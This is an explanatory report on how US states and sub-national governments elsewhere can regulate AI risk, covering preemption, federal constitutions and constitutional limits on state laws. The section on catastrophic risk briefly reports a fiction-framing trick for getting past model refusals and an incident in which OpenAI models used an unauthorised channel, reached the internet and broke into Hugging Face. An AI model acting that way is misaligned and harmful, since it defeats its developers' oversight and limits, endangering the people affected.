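# State and Federal Power over AI Risk: What a Sub-National Government Can Do

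## The question, the risks and the governments involved

A federation is a country whose constitution divides the power to govern between a national government and the governments of its parts, which are called states in the United States, Australia and India, provinces in Canada, and Länder in Germany. Neither level can change this division alone. The national government usually handles defence, foreign affairs and the currency, while the parts run schools and roads, though the details vary widely and every federation argues about them. The government of such a part is called a sub-national government, or "state" for short.

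These arguments now apply to artificial intelligence. A few companies train frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and offer them to users worldwide. (Statutes often set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations spent on training, and they tend to reserve the heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, usually companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.) The companies themselves warn of harm. Almost a third of the filing that Anthropic, one of these developers, made in November 2026 to sell shares to the public dealt with risks that its models could pose, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. How far can a state reduce such risks, and how does its power compare with that of the national government?

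Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because its states have legislated while Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws that states enacted in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier developers, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The closest thing to a national rule is a non-binding White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promise to police themselves.

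Many state officials would prefer that the federal government regulate AI. Twenty-three states asked Congress to do so, as ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, told the news service Capitol News Illinois, CBS News' source, that he would prefer one strong federal law on catastrophic risk to fifty different state laws. He sees states as filling a gap left by the federal government. Officials can want a federal law and still oppose a federal ban on state laws, as a group of attorneys general does in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. A state may be a poor substitute for a national government that regulates frontier AI, but still be the best regulator available as long as the national government does not.

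### Who acts within a state

A state is several actors with different powers. The legislature passes statutes, which can bind private companies. The governor signs or vetoes them and directs the state's agencies by executive order. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in 2023 to review their powers under existing law. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated AI developers in order to reduce extreme risks. Governors can issue executive orders quickly. Within one month in the autumn of 2026, the governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued orders on AI or took similar steps, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. But these orders mostly bind the state's own departments,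 and a governor generally needs a statute that allows it to impose new duties on a company.

Day to day, agencies write detailed rules, inspect, grant permits and buy software. The attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and, in most American states, is elected separately from the governor. Attorneys general sue companies under consumer-protection law and also sue the federal government. In December 2025 a presidential order directed the federal Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it deemed onerous. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

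Courts decide whether a state's AI law is valid, and these cases often end up before federal judges. State courts also hear claims from injured people under the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, so a company can face liability in a state whose legislature has passed no AI law.

In Australia, Canada, Germany and India, unlike in the United States, a state's head of government depends on a majority in the legislature and has no separate veto. A clash like the one over SB 1047 would normally happen inside the governing party.

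### Three groups of risk

Much of the confusion in debates about state AI law comes from treating "AI risk" as one thing. A state may be well placed to deal with one kind of harm but able to do almost nothing about another.

Some harm comes from a particular use of AI, such as when an employer buys software to rank job applicants and the software ranks women lower. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, in its original form, required developers and users of systems that make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing, employment, health care and education to take reasonable care against discrimination. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, list the conditions under which states govern well: markets that differ from place to place, consumers who gain more from local rules than companies lose from the lack of uniformity, and local regulators who know the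 business. Hiring tools and insurance models meet these conditions fairly well. The employer and the applicant are both in the state, and the state has probably been enforcing anti-discrimination law for decades.

Other harm comes from widely used products, such as a chatbot that talks to millions of people, some of them children, and gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice. The company may be on the other side of the country, but it sells to the state's residents, and the child and the evidence are within reach of the state's courts, much as with any faulty product from elsewhere. Utah, for example, requires chatbots in a number of applications to identify themselves as artificial.

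Most state AI legislation deals with uses and products. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that most of the AI laws states passed in 2024 were narrow: twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, mass injury or very large property damage from a single incident. Each statute sets its own threshold. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill with a typical definition. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, by conducting a cyberattack, or by acting harmfully without meaningful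 human oversight.

That definition covers two different mechanisms, which Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, described to CBS News. One is misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can get round the refusal, for instance by claiming to be writing a novel in which a character builds a weapon. The other is loss of human control, where the system acts in ways its developer did not intend. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI models communicated with one another through an unauthorised channel, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody died in the incident, which is good evidence that models can act outside the limits their developers set but much weaker evidence that they could kill on a large scale.

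Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Bommasani and colleagues, whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto, wrote that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, and that experts disagree about the probability. Legislators therefore cannot wait for injury statistics, as they might with a hiring tool. The law also cannot rely on making the company pay afterwards, because the damage might exceed the company's assets.

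Catastrophic risk is also the hardest of these for a state to deal with, mainly because the causes can lie outside its borders. Suppose a developer in California trains a model, a cloud company runs it on servers in Virginia, and someone abroad uses it to design a pathogen that kills people in Ohio. Ohio has no power over the training, the servers or the attacker, except to the extent that the developer wants customers in Ohio. Banning a biased hiring tool in Ohio protects job applicants there, but banning a dangerous frontier model leaves residents almost as exposed as before, because an attacker can use the model elsewhere.

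Many of the leading AI developers are based in California, so its legislature can regulate their work more directly than most states can. But even California's reach is limited. Three of the eight frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues listed as noteworthy in March 2025 came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

Economic theory supports the same conclusion. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the principle that each issue belongs to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. Nearly every state fails the second condition for frontier models. A state with no developers can impose a costly rule and leave others to bear the cost. The developers' home state has an incentive to regulate too lightly, because a strict rule would reduce its jobs and tax revenue while mostly protecting people who live elsewhere. Model development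 is also a national market with very high fixed costs and a fairly uniform product, which strengthens the case for one set of rules. Some state politicians accept this. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad federal preemption, would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and give Washington the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association proposes a similar split, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

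The theory assumes, however, that the national government will act. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that if it does not, a state may legislate to show that an approach works or to force Congress to act.

### How national law displaces state law

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law because the U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's legal primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer it. Courts may infer preemption because federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules, as with nuclear safety, or because state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

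Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum standard and states may set stricter ones. For example, the Clean Water Act lets a state set a pollution standard that is more protective than the federal one but not weaker, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group.

Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than federal law does. Federal meat-inspection law forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside California's slaughterhouse rules on that ground, although slaughterhouses could have complied with both the state and federal rules.

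A moratorium is a fixed-term federal ban on making or enforcing state laws on a subject. In 2025, the Senate rejected an AI moratorium that offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would freeze state laws about building AI for three years and impose federal duties on large developers.

A savings clause is a provision in a preemptive statute that specifies which state laws remain in force. The federal boat-safety act bars states from setting different safety standards but preserves liability at common law, and in 2002 the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause when it let a boat-safety claim proceed. According to the Congressional Research Service, cases about such clauses depend on their precise wording, so two statutes with savings clauses can preserve very different amounts of state law.

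### Four tests for a state measure

Almost any state can pass a law on AI, but governing AI risk effectively is harder. Four tests help assess whether a state can do it: authority, reach, capacity and durability.

The test of authority is whether the state may act at all. American states start from a strong position because they hold the police power, a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare, whereas Congress needs a specific grant of power in the Constitution. In other countries, the answer may depend on how the constitution lists subjects of legislation. The test also applies to the particular official, because a governor may lack the power to adopt a measure that the legislature could enact.

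Reach is whether the measure affects the source of the risk. An excellent rule on how hospitals use AI may have no effect on whether a developer checks if its next model could help with biological weapons. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would limit the reach of state measures. States could still regulate the use of AI within their borders but not how companies build it, which critics regard as the part that matters most for safety, according to Broadband Breakfast.

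Capacity is the ability to check and enforce. A state needs people who can tell a sound safety evaluation from a poor one, access to the information, and penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company. National regulators in other fields set a high standard: the Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to recruit AI specialists far more easily than states can. They also concede that the federal government was well behind the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, so the states' disadvantage is partly relative to what the federal government could build, rather than what it had. Capacity also includes speed. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland told CBS News in October 2026 that parts of an AI order he had signed in 2024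 were already "antiquated".

A measure may do well on all of these and still lack durability, meaning that the courts or the national government may block it. In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws on grounds that include unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. Congress can act faster than a court. Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in effect for less than a month when President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard.

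The tests can conflict, especially reach and durability. The closer a state comes to regulating how companies develop frontier models, the stronger the argument that it is making national policy, and the more reason the federal government has to intervene. There is some evidence that states already respond to this. The presidential order of December 2025 listed child safety and data-centre infrastructure among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Babwah Brennen found that state legislation in 2026 shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. He thinks federal pressure contributed to the shift, though topics vary from year to year anyway.

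### The levers

The tests apply to six main levers.

| Lever | What the state does | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate developers | Imposes duties on frontier developers, such as publishing safety plans or reporting incidents | Legislature, agencies, attorney general |
| Require audits | Makes developers submit their safety work to an outside assessor | Legislature, agencies |
| Order a stop | Forbids or suspends the development, release or use of a model | Legislature, governor, courts |
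| Buy | Sets conditions for the AI systems that the government itself purchases and uses | Governor, agencies |
| Sue | Seeks penalties, damages or court orders, or opens its courts to injured residents | Attorney general, courts |
| Permit | Grants, refuses or attaches conditions to approvals for data centres | Agencies, local governments |

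## How federal constitutions divide power over AI

No federal constitution lists artificial intelligence as a subject of legislation. The constitutions of the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and India, which date from 1787 to 1950, divide lawmaking under headings such as trade, defence, criminal law and telegraphs. To decide who may pass an AI law, a court works out what the law is really about and then looks for a heading that covers it. Often more than one heading does. For example, a rule that chatbots must respond safely to a suicidal teenager could count as consumer protection, health, communications or trade.

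A federal constitution must also assign power over subjects it does not list. The United States, Australia and Germany leave these to the states, whereas India gives them to the national parliament and Canada largely does the same. For AI, this default matters less than how broadly the courts read the national government's economic powers, although it would seem to favour American, Australian and German states because AI is a new subject. Frontier models are commercial products that large companies sell across borders, so a national legislature rarely needs a specific power over AI to regulate them.

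A law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents to a public authority can serve as a test case in all five countries. Such incidents include a model escaping its developer's control or giving someone real help with a weapon. California has already passed a law of this kind.

### The United States

Congress's most important power for AI comes from the Commerce Clause in Article I of the Constitution, which covers commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The Supreme Court has read this power broadly. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court upheld a federal limit on wheat that a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because many such farmers together would affect the national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it applied the same reasoning to cannabis that patients grew at home.

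Congress's power over commerce has limits. *United States v. Lopez* (1995) struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun near a school is not an economic activity. Training a model at enormous cost and selling access to it nationwide is much closer to the wheat growing that *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) allowed Congress to regulate. Congress could almost certainly regulate frontier developers, and the lack of a federal statute reflects politics rather than a lack of power.

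A state can regulate under its police power, but its laws must give way to valid federal law. Even where Congress is silent, they must respect the limits courts have set to protect interstate commerce. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes two doctrines that limit federal supremacy. Congress must speak clearly when it intends to displace core areas of state authority, a rule from *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991). It also may not "commandeer" a state by ordering its legislature or officials to carry out federal policy. Congress could therefore require developers to report incidents to a federal agency, but it could not make California's officials collect those reports. The rule against commandeering is of limited use to a state that wants to regulate, since Congress can impose duties on companies directly and displace the state's own.

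### Australia

Section 51 of the Australian Constitution lists most of the powers of the national (Commonwealth) parliament. Several could support an AI law. Parliament may legislate on trade with other countries and among the states, on defence, and on "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services", which the High Court has held to include radio and television. The external affairs power lets it carry out treaties, even on subjects that would otherwise belong to the states. In 1983 the High Court relied partly on this power to uphold federal laws that stopped Tasmania from building a dam in a World Heritage area. An international treaty on AI safety would therefore give the Commonwealth a stronger constitutional basis for an AI law.

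The corporations power is probably enough without any of these. Section 51(xx) covers "foreign corporations, and trading or financial corporations formed within the limits of the Commonwealth" (quoted in NSW Parliament, 2006). The leading case on how far those words go, the High Court of Australia's *State of New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia* (2006), concerned employment. Federal employment law had depended largely on a power to settle industrial disputes that extended beyond one state. In December 2005 Parliament passed the Work Choices Act, which relied mainly on the corporations power and directly set basic pay, hours and leave for companies' employees. Five states and two union organisations challenged the Act, and the sixth state, Tasmania, intervened on their side. They lost by five judges to two.

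The states argued that the power covered a company's dealings with outsiders but not with its own staff. They also argued that a law had to concern the company's character as a foreign, trading or financial body, and that the narrower power over industrial disputes limited the wider one. The majority rejected each argument. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Litigation notes No. 14* (2006), the judges held that Parliament may regulate a corporation's activities, relationships and business, impose obligations on it, and regulate the people through whom it acts. They also refused to narrow the power for the sake of a "federal balance", partly because the states had not defined that balance.

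Both dissenting judges thought the consequences would be enormous. Justice Michael Kirby listed fields, including schools, hospitals, town planning and energy, that could pass from state to federal regulation as corporations took over more services. Justice Ian Callinan warned that each state parliament could become "an impotent debating society".

Frontier developers are an easy case under this reading. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are companies formed abroad, and section 51(xx) covers all foreign corporations, so they are not affected by the question the Court left open, which is which Australian bodies count as trading corporations. The Commonwealth could order them to test models, keep records or report incidents without having to show that the activity crossed a state border.

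The states can still legislate on the same matters, because most section 51 powers are concurrent. If a state law conflicts with a Commonwealth law, section 109 makes the state law invalid to the extent of the inconsistency. As in the United States, two laws can conflict even if a company could obey both. The High Court finds a conflict when Parliament meant its Act to be the only law on a subject, which lawyers call "covering the field". In Work Choices, the Act listed the state laws it was meant to exclude. The challengers called this a bare attempt to exclude state law, but the majority accepted the list as a valid way to mark out the field, even though the Act did not deal in detail with everything inside it.

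A later federal law can therefore displace a state law. Suppose Victoria required incident reports from 2027, and in 2029 the Commonwealth passed its own scheme with a clause making it the only one in the country. Victoria's law would stop operating when the Commonwealth scheme began, without any vote in Victoria's parliament, and would take effect again if the Commonwealth repealed its scheme. A Commonwealth Act that only barred states from regulating AI, without setting any AI rules, would be harder to defend because there would be no federal scheme for it to make exclusive.

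Section 51(xxxvii) of the Australian Constitution also lets the Commonwealth Parliament legislate on matters that state parliaments choose to refer to it. In 1990, the High Court held that the corporations power did not cover the creation of companies. The states later referred that matter, and the national Corporations Act of 2001 rests partly on their referrals. Referrals could also fill gaps in a national AI law, for example by extending it to partnerships and individuals.

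The Commonwealth has so far left most of this power unused. In September 2024 its industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise regulators. New South Wales has rules for its own agencies' use of AI. Under the Commonwealth's current policy, a state that went further and regulated frontier developers would face no Commonwealth statute specific to frontier AI.

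### Canada

Canada's Constitution Act of 1867 contains two lists of mostly exclusive powers. Section 92 gives the provinces "property and civil rights in the province", which in practice covers most contracts, consumer sales and employment. Section 91 gives the federal Parliament criminal law, trade and commerce, and a residual power to make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada. Courts have read the trade and commerce power much more narrowly than its American counterpart, because a broad reading would leave little of the provincial power over property and civil rights.

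Two rulings on financial markets suggest how Canada's Parliament could draft an AI law under its power over trade and commerce. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a federal bill to regulate the whole securities industry. In 2018 it accepted a narrower draft aimed at systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down the wider financial system. By analogy, a federal statute confined to catastrophic risk from frontier models would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one covering every AI system.

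Parliament may also use criminal law to protect the public from dangerous products and substances. The provinces have no such power. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and media reports in September suggested that ChatGPT had coached her. The province could not amend the Criminal Code itself, so its attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to amend it so that AI companies would be accountable, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The federal justice minister's office replied that the Code already applied to technology companies. British Columbia could still change its own rules on civil liability, since lawsuits over injuries fall under property and civil rights.

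The residual power has a branch for matters of "national concern", which the Supreme Court of Canada's *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021) describes as well established but rarely applied. The case arose when Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged a 2018 federal Act that required provinces to price carbon emissions by January 2019 or accept a federal price. Six of the nine judges upheld the Act. A seventh agreed that the subject could be one of national concern but found the Act unconstitutional as drafted.

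Bankes, Leach and Olszynski, in *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test and Upholds Federal*, set out the majority's three steps:

1. Ottawa must prove, with evidence, that the matter is important enough to the country as a whole.
2. The matter must be single, distinct and indivisible. It has to differ in kind from provincial matters, and the provinces must be unable to deal with it. They are unable if they could not constitutionally pass the law even together, if one province's absence would endanger the scheme elsewhere, and if a province's failure to act would have grave consequences outside its borders.
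3. The harm from leaving Ottawa without the power must outweigh the intrusion on the provinces.

The second step rested largely on emissions data. Between 2005 and 2016, emissions fell by 22 percent in Ontario and 11 percent in Quebec, but increases of 14 percent in Alberta and 10.7 percent in Saskatchewan largely offset these reductions. Voluntary cooperation could not solve the problem because any province could withdraw.

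Frontier AI has a reasonable case for passing the test. The majority accepted a serious risk of future harm as sufficient and gave nuclear disaster as an example. It also ruled that inefficiency or extra cost from overlapping laws is insufficient, so companies' usual complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules would not be enough to win a Canadian case.

A federal AI law would be harder to support with evidence. No party in the carbon case disputed that climate change was real and dangerous, whereas experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The law would also have to be narrow. The majority upheld minimum national standards for the carbon price, which it distinguished from the regulation of emissions in general. A bill on "artificial intelligence" as such would probably look like a bundle of provincial matters. Courts have reason to be strict, because recognizing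 a national concern permanently gives Parliament exclusive jurisdiction over that matter, according to the headnote in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Supreme Court Reports* (2021). Under the double aspect doctrine, provinces can still regulate the same activity from a provincial angle, but the federal law prevails if the two conflict.

Ottawa has not tested any of this on AI. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act relied on the trade power and lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. In a June 2026 strategy, the federal government suggested it would not revive the Act soon and preferred narrower tools such as privacy reform and online safety, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s National AI Strategy*. Bill C-34 would impose a duty to act responsibly on AI chatbot companies. It was still before a House of Commons committee on 19 November 2026,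 according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). A planned federal regulator could fine companies up to $10 million or three percent of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*.

The provinces have legislated on uses of AI that fall clearly within their powers. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to disclose in job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants. Alberta's 2025 public-sector privacy law requires public bodies to tell people when they use automated systems to make decisions about them. Neither law regulates how developers build or test frontier models. BetaKit reported that the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, said provincial regulators can write rules for data centres with "more legislative teeth" than Ottawa's voluntary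 framework.

### Germany and the European Union

The German Basic Law lets the Länder legislate wherever it does not give power to the federation. Much economic regulation is concurrent, but the limits on the Länder are stricter than those on the Australian states. Under Article 72, the Länder may act on a concurrent subject only so long as, and to the extent that, the federation has not used its own power. Once a federal statute deals with a question exhaustively, a Land may not add to it, even if a company could comply with both laws.

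The federation is restricted too. To pass economic laws, it must show that a federal rule is necessary for equivalent living conditions or for legal or economic unity across the country. In 2015, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a federal childcare allowance that failed a test of this kind. Federal rules for a product that developers sell in the same form in all sixteen Länder would have a much better chance of passing it.

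In practice, European Union law has already settled most of the question. The EU AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting federal or Land law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission alone supervises and enforces these duties and can fine a company up to three percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

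The EU's AI Act leaves the German federal government with less room to regulate AI than the US federal government has, and Bavaria with far less than California. According to the Act's opening recital, one purpose is to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises it. Recitals explain a law but are not binding as articles are, so some of the limits on member states remain open to argument. The exceptions mostly concern how AI is used. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it permits stricter national rules on remote biometric identification and laws that are more favourable to workers. The Länder write their own police laws and run their schools, so they can, for example, bar their police from scanning faces in public. Each member state also chooses the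 authorities that supervise most AI systems other than general-purpose models, and Germany can give some of that work to Land bodies.

### India

India's constitution sorts subjects into three lists. The national parliament has exclusive power over the Union List, which includes communications and interstate trade. The State List includes public order, police and public health. Both levels may legislate on the Concurrent List, which includes criminal law, contracts and civil wrongs. Parliament also has power over any subject not on the State or Concurrent List, so a law about the internal safety practices of model developers would most naturally be Parliament's to pass.

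On a concurrent subject, Parliament's law normally prevails over a conflicting state law. Under an unusual exception in Article 254, the state law can prevail within that state if the President, who acts on the national cabinet's advice, assents to it. Parliament can still override the state law later. A state therefore needs the national government's consent to depart from national law, and it may lose that consent after an election.

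India already has a national reporting duty close to the test case. Since 2022, its computer emergency response agency has required companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. The duty does not cover dangerous behaviour by a model. Government guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI statute for now.

### One reporting law in five federations

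| Federation | Could the national legislature pass the reporting law? | Could a state pass it? | What could displace the state's law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, under the Commerce Clause | Yes, under the police power | A federal statute that preempts it |
| Australia | Yes, under the corporations power | Yes, if the developer has a real connection with the state | An inconsistent Commonwealth Act, under section 109 |
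| Canada | Probably, if the law is confined to serious risks | Probably, as a rule for business in the province | A conflicting federal Act, or a ruling that the matter is exclusively federal |
| Germany | Hardly; an EU duty already applies | Almost certainly not for the most capable models | The EU AI Act, then any federal statute |
| India | Yes, under communications or the residual power | Doubtful | Parliament's exclusive power, or a conflicting national law on a concurrent subject |

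A state's reporting duty could sometimes survive the creation of a national one. A developer can send the same report to two offices, so in the United States and Canada both duties could stand unless the state or provincial law frustrated the purpose of the federal one or, in the United States, Congress intended to displace it. The risk is greater for Australian states, because a court might read a thorough Commonwealth scheme as covering the field, and so overriding state law, even if the scheme never mentioned state law. The Commonwealth can normally prevent this with a clause saying that its Act leaves state laws in place. State governments would do well to ask for that clause while the bill is being drafted.

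Whether a Canadian province's AI law would be upheld would depend heavily on how the province wrote the penalties. A province may fine a company for breaking a valid provincial law, including one that requires reports. If the same statute imposed prison terms on executives who recklessly released a dangerous model, a court might conclude that it was criminal law, which only Parliament can make. The federal power over matters of national concern is a weaker basis for a reporting duty than it was for carbon pricing. If one province refused to require reports, the others could still require them from every developer that sells there, whereas extra emissions in Alberta cancelled cuts in Ontario. Ottawa would probably do better to rely on its trade or criminal law power.

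## Constitutional limits on state AI laws when Congress is silent

American states face constitutional limits on their AI laws even when Congress has passed none of its own. Judges have derived these limits from the Constitution to protect trade between the states, free speech and the federal government's control of foreign policy. A company can sue on any of these grounds, and so can the Justice Department through its AI Litigation Task Force.

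How much the constitutional limits matter depends on what the state wants to do. A legislature might require frontier developers to publish a safety plan describing how they test for catastrophic risk and guard against it. It might also require them to submit to an outside audit, or let an official order a developer to stop training or offering a model.

### Interstate commerce

The Supreme Court has long inferred from the Commerce Clause that states may not obstruct interstate commerce, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

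Courts first ask whether a law discriminates against business from other states. If it does, the state almost always loses, because it must prove that it has no other way to achieve a legitimate aim. New Jersey lost in 1978 after it closed its landfills to other states' waste. A law requiring AI developers to write safety plans would pass this test if it treated developers in San Francisco and Seattle alike, even in a state with no developers of its own. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations, although every producer was from out of state.

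A legislature is more likely to exceed constitutional limits when it requires audits. In 1951 the Court struck down an ordinance in Madison, Wisconsin, that allowed the sale of pasteurised milk only from plants within five miles of the city centre. A law that accepted audits only from firms based in the state would have the same defect.

Even a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, although the company already had a packing plant 31 miles away in California. The Court found that Arizona's interest in having its name on the boxes could not justify the cost of a new plant. The law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points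 out that this test depends heavily on the facts of each case and that courts routinely defer to states that plausibly invoke public safety.

Publishing a safety plan is a small burden, since a company can write one document and post it for everyone. Audits cost more, and the burden grows if each state requires its own auditor and standard. A state could reduce that burden by accepting equivalent audits from elsewhere. A stop order could make a developer lose its sales in the state or an expensive training run, so the state would need much better evidence of danger.

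A stronger argument for developers than cost is that one state's frontier law regulates the whole country. A developer trains one model and uses the same weights (the numbers that training produces) to serve users everywhere. If California requires a safety test before release, users in Ohio must wait for it too, although they have no vote in California. A legal duty that depends on training compute can also apply wherever the training takes place. If two states make contradictory demands about how to train a model, the developer cannot meet both with the same model.

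Pork producers made much the same argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cages too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so the costs fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. The producers claimed that their supply chain was too integrated to keep pigs bound for California separate. They asked the Court to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid if its practical effect was to control business in other states.

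All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the older cases behind it had concerned protectionist laws, such as a Connecticut law that made brewers promise not to charge more there than in neighbouring states. A company that sells in several states must normally comply with the laws of each, even if it has to change how it operates in its home state.

The justices were less united on the *Pike* test, and the producers lost by five votes to four. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh a moral interest in animal welfare against money. That reasoning might not protect a state AI law, because courts are more used to weighing safety against cost. A developer with detailed evidence of a national burden could therefore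 do better than the pork producers, although an unknown probability of catastrophe would make the weighing difficult for either side.

The pork decision also left state laws open to challenge if they directly regulate transactions between outsiders with no connection to the state. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, left in place a block on Minnesota's limit on generic drug prices because the limit reached sales wholly outside the state. By contrast, a federal court in Colorado threw out a challenge to a drug-discount law after finding that an industry group had not shown that the law controlled business outside the state, according to Law360's *Colo. Exits Pharma Group's Challenge Of Drug Discount Law*.

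The wording of a stop order therefore matters a great deal. An order not to offer a model to people in California would resemble the pork law, and California could also regulate training within its borders. But it would probably lose if it ordered a company to stop training in Texas or to stop serving customers in Ohio. Developers can sometimes vary a product by state. After Minnesota banned AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its chatbot Grok in that state before a judge had ruled on the company's request to block the law (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). That weakens the argument about products, though switching off a feature for some users is much easier than training a different model for them.

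### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels speech, so the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. Even ordinary product labels might fail it, so courts apply a more lenient standard to many commercial disclosures.

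That standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, and Ohio wanted him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a disclosure if:

1. it consists of purely factual and uncontroversial information about the speaker's own goods or services;
2. it is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, such as preventing deception; and
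3. it is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this standard to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, including some run by opponents of abortion, tell patients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and that abortion was a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states, set another limit in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on contested political subjects.

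The closest precedent for a safety plan is a climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* describes a two-to-one ruling on three reporting requirements. Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about their business. For this requirement the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more demanding than *Zauderer* but less so than strict scrutiny. It held that California probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which were too remote from their own business, or climate-related financial risks, which require predictive and subjective judgements.

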